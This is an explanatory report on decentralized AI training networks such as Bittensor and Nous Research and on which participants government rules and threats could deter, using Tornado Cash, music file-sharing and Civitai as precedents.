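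In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network while publicly claiming that he no longer ran it. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare said Steeves had cut off the payments that supported Covenant AI's subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied being able to do so. Four days after the departure, Steeves had relaunched one of the subnets as Teutonic and was promising a trillion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*.

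By August the new subnet had produced a model through an open contest. Participants, called miners, took the best model so far, improved it however they liked and submitted the result, which replaced the leader only if it was measurably better at predicting text. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that the contest ran for 70 days and the lead changed 203 times. The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but scored higher on average across 11 tests. The technical report lists four people by name, including Steeves, but none of the miners.

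Pluralis Research, another startup, splits the model among contributors, so each computer needs to hold only part of it and people can contribute ordinary consumer hardware. Epoch AI credits the company with a model of 8 billion parameters and another of 7.5 billion trained through a volunteer network.

### How far these projects trail the largest companies

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs used about 1,000 times less computing power than the largest models of the time. Decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading companies' runs. But Epoch AI doubted that decentralized runs would catch up this decade, mainly because catching up would require gathering an enormous amount of hardware.

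Adding contributors also becomes less worthwhile as a project grows. Going from one machine to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. By extrapolation, a network of 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computing as a single data center to get the same result.

Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026 and did not change this much. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026. A government worried about the most capable AI would therefore have little reason at present to threaten anyone in these projects. It might have a reason if the projects kept growing, or if it worried about models that no company could withdraw.

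### Which rules reach them

Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, measured in arithmetic operations. A standard estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training text. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, sets out the main thresholds, which compare with Covenant-72B as follows.

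| Rule or proposal | Threshold, in operations | Threshold compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty: governments monitor training | 10²² | About one-fiftieth |
| Proposed treaty: ban on training a new model | 10²⁴ | About 2 times |
| EU AI Act: safety evaluations and adversarial testing | 10²⁵ | About 20 times |
| California's SB 53: transparency and incident reports | 10²⁶ | About 200 times |

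Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider that publishes a model below the 10²⁵ threshold under a free and open license does not have to prepare most of the technical documentation required of other providers. It must still respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data, which could be difficult for an open contest. Teutonic-I's publishers do not identify the 12 datasets involved, and since each miner chose how to train, they may not know everything that went into the model.

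People who modify somebody else's model can also become providers under the Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Refining a finished model usually takes much less, so most users who adapt one for their own purposes would not become providers. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

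An American maintainer of a decentralized project has little to fear from recent federal and state AI policy. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish open models. California's legislature then passed SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million, but only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

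Both the European and the Californian law place their main duties on whoever develops or releases a model. Neither makes it an offence to invest in a training project, lend it a chip or run its model at home. Even the developer can be hard to identify. Nous Research clearly develops Hermes, but many miners made Teutonic-I, each building on the previous winner's work. A duty to report the total computing can be met only if someone has added it up.

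The proposed treaty would go much further. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, drafted it in 2025, and no country has adopted it. Besides limiting training, it would require the owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to register it and accept monitoring. These rules would cover compute donors, the people and firms that lend processors to a shared training run, whether or not anyone pays them.

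The exact threshold determines which contributors would have had to register. By the manufacturer's figures, a B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so the eight B200s that each Covenant-72B contributor needed are equivalent to about 18 H100s, and every contributor would have had to register. INTELLECT-1's contributors used eight H100s each and would not have had to, although governments would have monitored the training run itself.

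Rahman, who also works at the institute, thinks the 16-chip rule is not enough and wants owners to register clusters with a lot of memory too. He also recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting, each of which would expose a different role. Whistleblowers would probably come from the maintainers, chip tracking would lead to compute donors, and accountants could find whoever paid. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that governments could ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or have intelligence agencies search for hidden training runs.

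These rules could start to matter if decentralized projects grow. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, could have carried out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak. An AI project that used as much computing would exceed the EU's threshold for safety duties.

### Funders

The funders are easy to find because they announce their investments. A venture capital firm also has a lot to lose besides the money it put into one startup, including its other companies, its own investors and its license to do business. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware around the world and need their government's permission for some of those sales, so they might worry more about losing that permission than about losing a small investment.

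Funders also have little reason to defy the law. Some share the projects' ideals. A Paradigm partner, for example, praised Nous's "open, community-oriented approach". But a fund that invests to make a profit would probably stop if a clear rule made the investment illegal. In Trager and Zagorcheva's terms, funders are less motivated people whose property and standing a state can threaten.

A threat to investors may come too late. Paradigm's $50 million went largely to computing and research, and frightening Paradigm now would not get it back. Nous also found another lead investor within about 15 months. But the investment was lawful then, so this is weak evidence of how many firms would step in under a new law against it, which would frighten every investor at once.

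Bittensor also has a source of money that doesn't depend on investors. The network pays its contributors in newly created TAO tokens, which have value because thousands of people are willing to buy them. The government could not easily threaten all the buyers, but it could threaten the exchanges where they trade. The token's price is also sensitive to bad news. When Covenant AI left, TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours, which cut the value of every contributor's pay by 15 percent until the price partly recovered.

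### Maintainers

Maintainers write, review and release a project's code. There are few of them, and most use their real names. Nine people signed the Covenant-72B report, and Nous had about 20 employees. Maintainers could lose their careers, their reputations and often shares or tokens in the project. They could also go to prison if a law provided for it, and prosecutors have already charged developers of other kinds of decentralized software.

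Some maintainers care about more than a salary. Nous has written that the development of superintelligence must not be left "solely in the hands of a few corporations and oligarchs". Dare left Bittensor because he thought one man controlled it, and said his team would continue its work elsewhere. People like this may put up with more pressure than an investor would. But a government could give them much of what they want by letting them keep publishing models below a legal limit.

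The best available test of how easily a project can replace its maintainers came in 2026, when a Bittensor subnet lost the whole team behind its greatest success. The subnet was running again within four days. The new team changed the method so that miners, rather than maintainers, made most of the training decisions, and its model did better on tests than the old one.

This does not mean that maintainers are interchangeable. Steeves had helped to found the network and was one of the few people with the knowledge and standing to take over. The contest also delivered far less than he had promised. Above all, Dare's team left after a quarrel. If a government had arrested them instead, Steeves would have had to consider whether he would be next.

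Bittensor also depends on a small group for changes to the network. The Block reports that three people manage the keys that approve upgrades. If Dare is right that Steeves controls the other two, a government would need to deter only one maintainer to block future changes. But the blockchain would keep running, and paying contributors, under the existing rules.

### Compute donors

Compute donors differ from one another more than people in any other role. Oracle is a public company with lawyers, government contracts and a lot to lose, while a Bittensor miner might be anyone, in any country. Nous's co-founder Karan Malhotra told Schwartz that the company thinks of lending computers "less as a donation but more as a transaction". Lending computers to Bittensor is also more of a transaction.

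People who do something for money and have other customers should be easy to deter. Suppose a firm could earn $2,000 a month by renting a machine to a training project, or $1,800 by renting it to someone else. If renting to the project broke a registration rule and the fine was $50,000, a monthly chance of detection above 0.4 percent would make the firm choose the other customer. Nous has pointed out that compute providers can leave a run when a better opportunity comes up. They give up very little by leaving, unlike a terrorist recruiter who loses his friends by quitting. Volunteers like those who helped Pluralis earn no money, so what they would risk depends on how much they care about the project.

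Contributors are hard to find because Bittensor publishes their identification numbers and payments but not their names, and a number can pass from one owner to another. Investigators might get further by asking companies that the contributors deal with. Covenant-72B's contributors needed Cloudflare accounts. A machine with eight B200s costs several hundred thousand dollars, so many contributors probably rented theirs from cloud firms, which would have billing records. Anyone who wants to spend TAO usually has to sell it first, often on an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

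Compute donors are also the easiest to replace, because the projects' designers planned for them to leave. Templar kept slightly more contributors active than it needed, so that a spare could replace anyone who dropped out, and its rewards attracted newcomers when others left. In an average round, about 24 contributors were active and the validator used the work of about 17.

If a threat had deterred seven in ten contributors, about seven of the 24 would have remained, and the run would have taken more than twice as long. But at least 70 contributors took part over the whole run, and 21 of those would have remained. If all 21 had joined at the same time, the run need not have slowed down. When Lidin and colleagues had fewer contributors than planned, they extended the training schedule and carried on.

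The threat would work better if it reached the few large suppliers of computing power. Psyche refined Hermes 4.3 on 24 machines in data centers. A project that relies on a handful of data-center firms could lose most of its computing power if their lawyers advised them to withdraw.

### Users

Users are the largest and least visible group. Nous says people have downloaded its Hermes models more than 50 million times, though one person can account for many downloads. Nous designed Hermes 4.3 to run on an ordinary user's computer, and someone who runs it there leaves little trace after the download. Teutonic-I, by contrast, had only 181 downloads in a month.

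A business that builds a product on one of these models has customers and a reputation to protect, and would probably switch to another model if using that one became illegal. A hobbyist has less to lose and is much less likely to be caught. Threatening everyone who might download a model would be about as impractical as threatening all of a terrorist group's sympathizers.

A project also doesn't need users to train a model. They matter mostly because they attract money. The Block linked Nous's 2026 funding round to developers' growing interest in its Hermes agent, so deterring business users might eventually discourage investors too. But deterring users wouldn't affect copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

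### Hosts, exchanges and cloud firms

Several of these projects depend on ordinary outside companies. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts the published weights of INTELLECT-2, Hermes 4.3, Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I. Cloudflare stored the updates that Covenant-72B's contributors shared with each other. Cryptocurrency exchanges convert tokens into money that can pay for electricity.

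A government could reach these companies more easily than it could reach thousands of users or miners. The companies are well known, have lawful businesses to protect and can close an account in minutes. For the same reasons, they might respond to a vague threat by dropping harmless projects along with dangerous ones, as banks did with Somali customers.

Projects can also replace the companies that host their models and updates, with some trouble. Developers could move a model to another website or let users share it directly, and contributors could store their updates with another firm. Hugging Face can stop new downloads from its own site, but anyone who already has the weights can pass them on.

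| Role | What its holders could lose | Visibility | Numbers | Ease of replacement | Rules that reach them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | Capital, other business, reputation | High; most announce their investments | A few firms per project; thousands of token buyers | Easy while investing is lawful, probably hard if it is not | No direct duty in the EU or California; forensic accounting proposed |
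| Maintainers | Liberty, career, shares or tokens | High; most use their names | About 5 to 20 per project | Days in Bittensor's case, but few people had the skill and standing | EU AI Act and SB 53, mostly through the company that releases the model |
| Compute donors: data-center firms | Contracts, licenses, reputation | High | A handful | Moderate | Registration of clusters under the proposed treaty |
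| Compute donors: miners and volunteers | Hardware, income, fines | Low; known by number or handle | Dozens to hundreds | Very easy; the software expects them to leave | Registration, if their clusters are large enough |
| Users | Business users: customers and reputation; hobbyists: little | Low | Possibly millions | Not needed for training | EU AI Act, if they modify a model heavily and release it |
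| Hosts, exchanges and cloud firms | A large lawful business | High | A few major ones | Moderate | Existing sanctions and financial laws for exchanges; registration for large clusters under the proposed treaty |

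## What happened when governments pressed the people behind decentralized software?

No government appears to have tried to deter a decentralized AI project role by role, so nobody knows how funders, maintainers or compute donors would respond. The closest evidence comes from cryptocurrency mixers, music file-sharing programs and a website where people share AI image models. Governments, record companies or payment firms pressured the people behind each of these, and in several cases researchers measured what happened.

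### What Tornado Cash did

Ethereum is a blockchain that runs programs and records payments, and anyone can read its records. If a tenant pays rent from an Ethereum address, the landlord can see what else that address holds and spends. Tornado Cash, a program that appeared in 2019, hid the link between the sending and receiving addresses.

1. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and keeps a secret code.
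2. Other users deposit the same amount, so all the deposits look alike.
3. Later, the user withdraws 1 ether to a new address, with a mathematical proof that he made one of the deposits. The proof does not reveal which one.
4. Usually a middleman called a relayer submits the withdrawal for a fee.

The protection depends on how many other people use the pool. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, a study of seven years of Ethereum records by the data company Bitquery, compares it to hiding in a crowd. A withdrawal could belong to any unclaimed deposit in the pool, so an observer can narrow down its source much more easily when there are nine deposits than when there are 1,000.

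In 2020 the developers, Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, gave up their ability to change the pools. After that, nobody could alter or delete them, though people still had to run the website and relay withdrawals.

### The 2022 sanctions

On August 8, 2022, the U.S. Department of the Treasury added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. According to the department's announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), Tornado Cash had been used to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean state hackers.

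The Treasury's $7 billion figure seems to include a lot of lawful money. Bitquery's quarterly figures add up to about $7.4 billion in ether deposits by the end of June 2022, so the Treasury apparently counted nearly every deposit as laundering. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of the volume was not illicit.

The Treasury described the goal of sanctions as "not to punish, but to bring about a positive change in behavior". Nobody could reprogram the pools, so the threat of sanctions could only influence people, such as relayers who might quit or users who might stop depositing.

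Companies reacted within days. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, took down Tornado Cash's code and suspended the developers' accounts. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze the coins it could reach at the listed addresses. Firms that connect users' wallets to Ethereum blocked requests to the pools, and the main Tornado Cash websites went offline. Dutch police arrested Pertsev in Amsterdam on August 10.

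Relayers also had reason to worry, because they were identifiable people who earned money from each withdrawal. Bitquery found that three of the largest relayers processed their last withdrawal within days of the announcement, and that seven of the ten largest never returned.

### How far use fell

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, measured Tornado Cash's use on three blockchains. Within a month of the sanctions, transactions had fallen by more than 90 percent on all of them. Two of the blockchains had weaker ties to American companies than Ethereum, but their users left Tornado Cash at nearly the same rate. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this was because popular wallets use the same compliance software on every blockchain.

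Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, found a smaller drop in Tornado Cash transactions on Ethereum: 72 percent. They compared the weekly average from 2020 until the sanctions with the average from then until December 2023. The earlier average includes Tornado Cash's quiet first months, and the later one includes a partial recovery, so the two results are compatible.

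Many users seem to have stopped mixing altogether. Wu and Bear found that average daily transactions across all of Ethereum's privacy services fell by 48 percent. Others moved to Railgun, whose share of those transactions rose from 13 percent in 2022 to 71 percent in 2025. Since 2023 Railgun has checked deposits against lists of stolen funds, so users who switched to it were doing roughly what the Treasury wanted.

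The mix of people using Tornado Cash changed after the sanctions. The share of depositors who had received their money from a centralized exchange, which usually checks its customers' identities, fell from about 14 percent to less than 3 percent. Some of that drop came from exchanges blocking transfers rather than users deciding to leave. Thieves were harder to discourage. Wu and Bear cite a study in which attackers used Tornado Cash in 78 percent of Ethereum-related security incidents through mid-2025. As with Muslim charities after September 11, the threat was probably most effective against people who had done nothing wrong.

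### One willing company was enough

Someone also has to add each Tornado Cash transaction to the blockchain. Specialized firms called builders collect transactions into blocks, and participants called proposers choose which block to add next. Brownworth and colleagues followed 12 builders that together produced 79 percent of Ethereum's blocks.

For the first year, several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. The Treasury had never before sanctioned software that nobody controlled, and its guidance did not make clear whether a builder was breaking the law. In August 2023, a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions. Within weeks, most of the large builders still including these transactions stopped. From then until early December, one company, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through the 12 firms, although it produced only about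 a tenth of Ethereum's blocks.

The ruling made the legal threat clearer, and more builders complied. But the transactions kept going through, because they needed only one willing builder. If Titan had also stopped, users would have had to rely on much smaller firms.

Brownworth and colleagues think the holdouts acted on principle, because blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees than other blocks. This is not very convincing. A builder earns a fee for each transaction it includes, so a firm that didn't bother to filter its customers would have behaved the same way.

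### The appeal and the recovery

Six users sued the Treasury, arguing that it had no power to block the pools. American sanctions law covers property in which a foreigner has an interest. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the Texas judge had found such an interest because the pools earned revenue for the holders of Tornado Cash's token, who voted on how to run the project.

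An appeals court reversed that decision on November 26, 2024. It held that the unchangeable pools were not property because nobody could own them, control them or exclude anyone from them (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The Texas judge had compared the pools to vending machines, but the appeals judges answered that a vending machine has an owner (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025). Their reasoning would not protect a project whose maintainers can still change or switch off the software.

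The Treasury did not appeal, and it removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025. OFAC, the Treasury office that manages sanctions, kept one person on the list (OFAC, 2025). The DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025) identifies that person as Semenov.

Researchers disagree about whether deposits recovered after the delisting. Cristodaro and colleagues followed the pools until June 2025 and saw no substantial rebound. But Bitquery counted 69 percent more deposits in April 2025 than in March, and more than twice as many wallets making them. Deposits in the ether pools rose from 4,398 in the first quarter of 2025 to 9,520 in the second. Cristodaro and colleagues had only three months of data after the delisting, and 9,520 deposits would still look low on a graph that included the 22,498 of spring 2022. Bitquery's longer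 record is better evidence, since by July 2026 Tornado Cash was having its busiest month ever.

Most of the evidence about terrorists shows only what happened after a government applied pressure. In this case, use of the software fell when the threat began and rose within weeks of its removal, although the software itself stayed the same. That makes it much more likely that the threat caused the fall.

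But a third of the depositors did not come back, and the threat continued to affect ordinary users after it ended. The 100 largest wallets now supply 42 percent of the ether deposited, up from 24 percent before the sanctions. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) attributes most of the $57 million deposited in one day to a single hacker.

### Prosecuting the developers

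The appeal ruling protected the code but not the people who had built a business around it. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of laundering $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court rejected his defense that nobody could control the pools, reasoning that he had helped design them that way. In February 2025 he left prison under electronic monitoring to prepare his appeal.

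American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Two years later a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on those. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Semenov was outside the United States and did not stand trial.

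Samourai Wallet was a Bitcoin application with a built-in mixer. Its developers, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, had a weaker defense because they ran the server that coordinated the mixing. The mixing stopped in April 2024, when police arrested them and authorities seized the server. Both men pleaded guilty to the same unlicensed-business charge. In November 2025 a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. The following month President Trump said he would look into a pardon for Rodriguez. By then, an anonymous group had published its own version of the application and restarted the mixing.

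The arrests also frightened people who had not been charged. The company behind Wasabi, a rival wallet, closed its mixing service within six weeks, and volunteers set up replacements. The French maker of Phoenix, a wallet with no mixer, withdrew it from American app stores. Phoenix returned about a year later, after the Justice Department had told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers and wallets for what their users did. This is a clear case of deterrence, because Phoenix's maker could have continued but chose not to until the threat eased, although the work it stopped was lawful.

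American policy then moved further toward protecting developers. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that after Storm's conviction the Justice Department announced it would stop bringing this charge against developers of decentralized finance applications. An official said this applied only to software that is truly decentralized and whose developers never control users' money. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed a cryptocurrency bill with similar protection, and in January 2026 Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a separate bill on the subject.

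A developer could still draw mixed lessons. The Samourai sentences came after the department's announcement. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of the older mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. People who operate a service seem to face much more risk than those who only write code, though Storm's case shows that the boundary is unclear.

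### The music industry's lawsuits

Record companies had tried threatening people in different roles two decades earlier. Napster, which let people copy songs from one another's computers, kept a central index of who had which song. The companies sued, and Napster shut down in July 2001 after a court ordered it to block copyrighted songs. Its users moved to programs such as Kazaa, which had no central index to shut down.

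In September 2003 the industry began suing the users. It pursued about 35,000 people over five years, and most settled for a few thousand dollars. If 20 million Americans were sharing music, each had about a 1 in 570 chance of being pursued. With a typical settlement of $4,000, the expected cost was about $7 a person.

The lawsuits had a larger effect at first than this suggests, probably because the news coverage made people overestimate the risk. In telephone surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 percent in the spring of 2003 to 14 percent that winter. Some may have kept downloading but stopped admitting it. Thomas Karagiannis and colleagues measured traffic on major internet links and found no decline in file sharing through 2004.

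Sudip Bhattacharjee and three other business researchers tracked what more than 2,000 people offered on the networks, which avoided the problem of dishonest answers. The heaviest sharers, whom the industry had said it would sue first, cut back much more than the others. But plenty of music remained available, because a few willing sharers are enough to keep a song spreading.

Sweden provides a cleaner test, because a new law in April 2009 let copyright holders identify the person behind an internet address. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang estimated that internet traffic fell by 16 percent and music sales rose by 36 percent in the first six months. Most of the effect then disappeared, possibly because people noticed how few cases reached court.

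Suing companies worked somewhat better. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company could be liable for encouraging its users to infringe copyright. In October 2010 a judge used the same principle against LimeWire, the most popular file-sharing program. NPD, a market research firm, reported that 9 percent of American internet users were getting music from such programs at the end of that year, down from 16 percent three years earlier. Some LimeWire users moved to FrostWire, a program built from LimeWire's published code, and its share of file sharers doubled to 21 percent within a quarter. Convenient legal services later gave people another reason to stop using file-sharing programs.

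Record companies and music publishers also sued Napster's funders. One was Bertelsmann, a German media company that had lent Napster money and eventually paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements. Another was Hummer Winblad, a venture capital firm that had invested in Napster. Michael Carrier, a law professor, later interviewed 31 people from technology firms, record companies and venture capital. Many told him that the lawsuits had scared investors away from digital music, including from start-ups that wanted to sell it legally. These were recollections from people with an interest in the subject, and Carrier could not count the companies that were never founded. Still, their account is plausible because investors had other places to put their money.

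### Civitai and its payment company

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating AI models and smaller add-ons, including ones that reproduce a particular person's face. In May 2025 its card payment processor dropped it over sexual content, even though Civitai had tightened its rules the month before. The same week, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws.

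No court or regulator had ordered the payment company to act. Like the banks that dropped Somali customers, it stood to lose much more than it earned in fees. Civitai found other ways to take payments but kept the ban, which covered harmless portraits as well as abusive ones.

In July the news site 404 Media found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. Civitai blocked visitors from Britain that month because of the cost and legal risk of complying with Britain's Online Safety Act, so British users with lawful interests lost access too.

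### Who stopped and who took over

| Role | Who stopped or cut back | Who moved or took over | Lawful activity that suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Most Tornado Cash depositors; the heaviest music sharers | Railgun gained mixer users; Kazaa and FrostWire gained music sharers | Ordinary financial privacy |
| Middlemen | Seven of the ten largest relayers; most large block builders | Other relayers; Titan Builder | Ordinary users' withdrawals |
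| Developers | Samourai's founders, after arrest; Wasabi's company | An anonymous group and volunteers | Phoenix, a wallet with no mixer |
| Funders | Investors in digital music, by their own account | Few, for several years | Start-ups that wanted to sell music legally |
| Hosts and payment firms | GitHub and Circle; Civitai's card processor | Hugging Face, without seeking the models | Teaching and research on the code; harmless portraits |

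Hosts and payment firms gave in fastest, often before anyone had threatened them directly. Wasabi's company was deterred, since it chose to close its service, but Samourai's founders do not count as deterred because the police stopped them. The evidence on funders is the weakest because it comes mostly from interviews.

### Compute is different from a job for one person

Titan Builder could do the job alone because one firm is enough to put a transaction on a blockchain. Releasing an AI model is similar. If 60 of the 100 people who hold a finished model are too frightened to publish it, any of the other 40 still can.

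Training is different, because compute donors pool their processors. Suppose 100 equal donors would finish a training run in 100 days. Ignoring the cost of coordinating them, the time needed is:

**planned time ÷ share of computing power that remains**

| Donors who leave, out of 100 | Days to finish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 60 | 250 |
| 90 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 10,000 |

If 60 of the 100 donors leave, the run takes 250 days instead of 100. If another 30 leave, it takes 1,000 days, and the model will probably be out of date when it's finished. A government therefore doesn't need to deter every donor, but it has to deter a large majority, and newcomers can undo the effect. If 30 new donors join the 40 who remain after the first 60 leave, the run takes 143 days.

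Donors rarely contribute equal amounts. If ten data-center companies supply 60 percent of the computing power, deterring those ten has the same effect as deterring 60 out of 100 equal donors. Like GitHub and Circle, these companies would probably withdraw quickly once a clear rule forbade them to take part. Anonymous individuals are more like relayers, in that many would quit but others could take over.

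### Which people in an AI project could a threat deter?

Funders seem the easiest to deter. A large training run needs tens of millions of dollars, and few investors can supply that much. If one withdraws, a group of hobbyists can't replace the money. The Napster lawsuits suggest that investors notice when others are sued over what they funded. Projects that pay contributors in their own tokens, as Bittensor does, may be vulnerable even without a threat to investors, because sanctions could make the tokens worth less. Tornado Cash's token lost about 60 percent of its market value within days of the sanctions.

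Maintainers who work under their own names at a company would probably obey a clear rule too, since Phoenix's maker gave in to a much vaguer threat. Others might work anonymously, as Samourai's successors did, but those successors started from a finished program. Someone who takes over a large training run has to keep dozens of unreliable machines working together for weeks and persuade people to pay for them. Few people have done that, so the maintainer of a large run may be much harder to replace than the maintainer of a small application.

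Tornado Cash is most misleading as a precedent for decentralized AI when it comes to users. Each person who left a pool made it less private for those who remained, which gave them a reason to leave too. A language model on someone's laptop works equally well however many people use it, so deterring some users would not drive away the rest.

The main limit on threatening the people who make AI models is that nobody, including them, can recall the weights once they are published, just as Tornado Cash's developers could not delete the pools. If a host such as Hugging Face removed a banned model, determined users would probably copy it elsewhere, as Civitai's users did. Imprisoning a maintainer might prevent the next model but would leave every copy of the last one working. The next model may matter more, because published weights fall behind newer systems, but the threat would come too late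 to prevent the release of an older model that is already dangerous.

### Speech, open research and people out of reach

Threatening people who publish models may restrict free expression. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. After GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who used it in his teaching, posted a copy. The Treasury then explained that Americans could still publish, study and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it. Model weights are harder to classify as expression, since they are computer-produced numbers that no person can read. The free-expression objection is stronger against a ban on publishing research or code than against a rule on running a large cluster of chips.

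A government that deters open research could also lose its benefits. Outside scientists can examine a published model's internal workings and test it for flaws without a company's permission. In July 2024 an American government review of open-weight models concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them and recommended watching for new risks. The case for restriction gets stronger as models become more capable, because publication can't be reversed. But a vague threat would probably drive away university researchers, who can change subjects, before it stopped anyone determined to cause harm.

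Some contributors would be beyond the state's reach. American prosecutors charged Semenov but could not bring him to trial. One of Nous Research's recent models started from weights published by ByteDance in China, where an American ban would have little effect unless the Chinese government agreed with it. But foreigners are not always out of reach. Tornado Cash also lost users on blockchains with weaker American ties, who depended on wallets whose makers wanted to avoid trouble with the American government. A training project that rents its machines from American cloud companies is similarly vulnerable, unlike a foreign laboratory with its own chips and its government's support.
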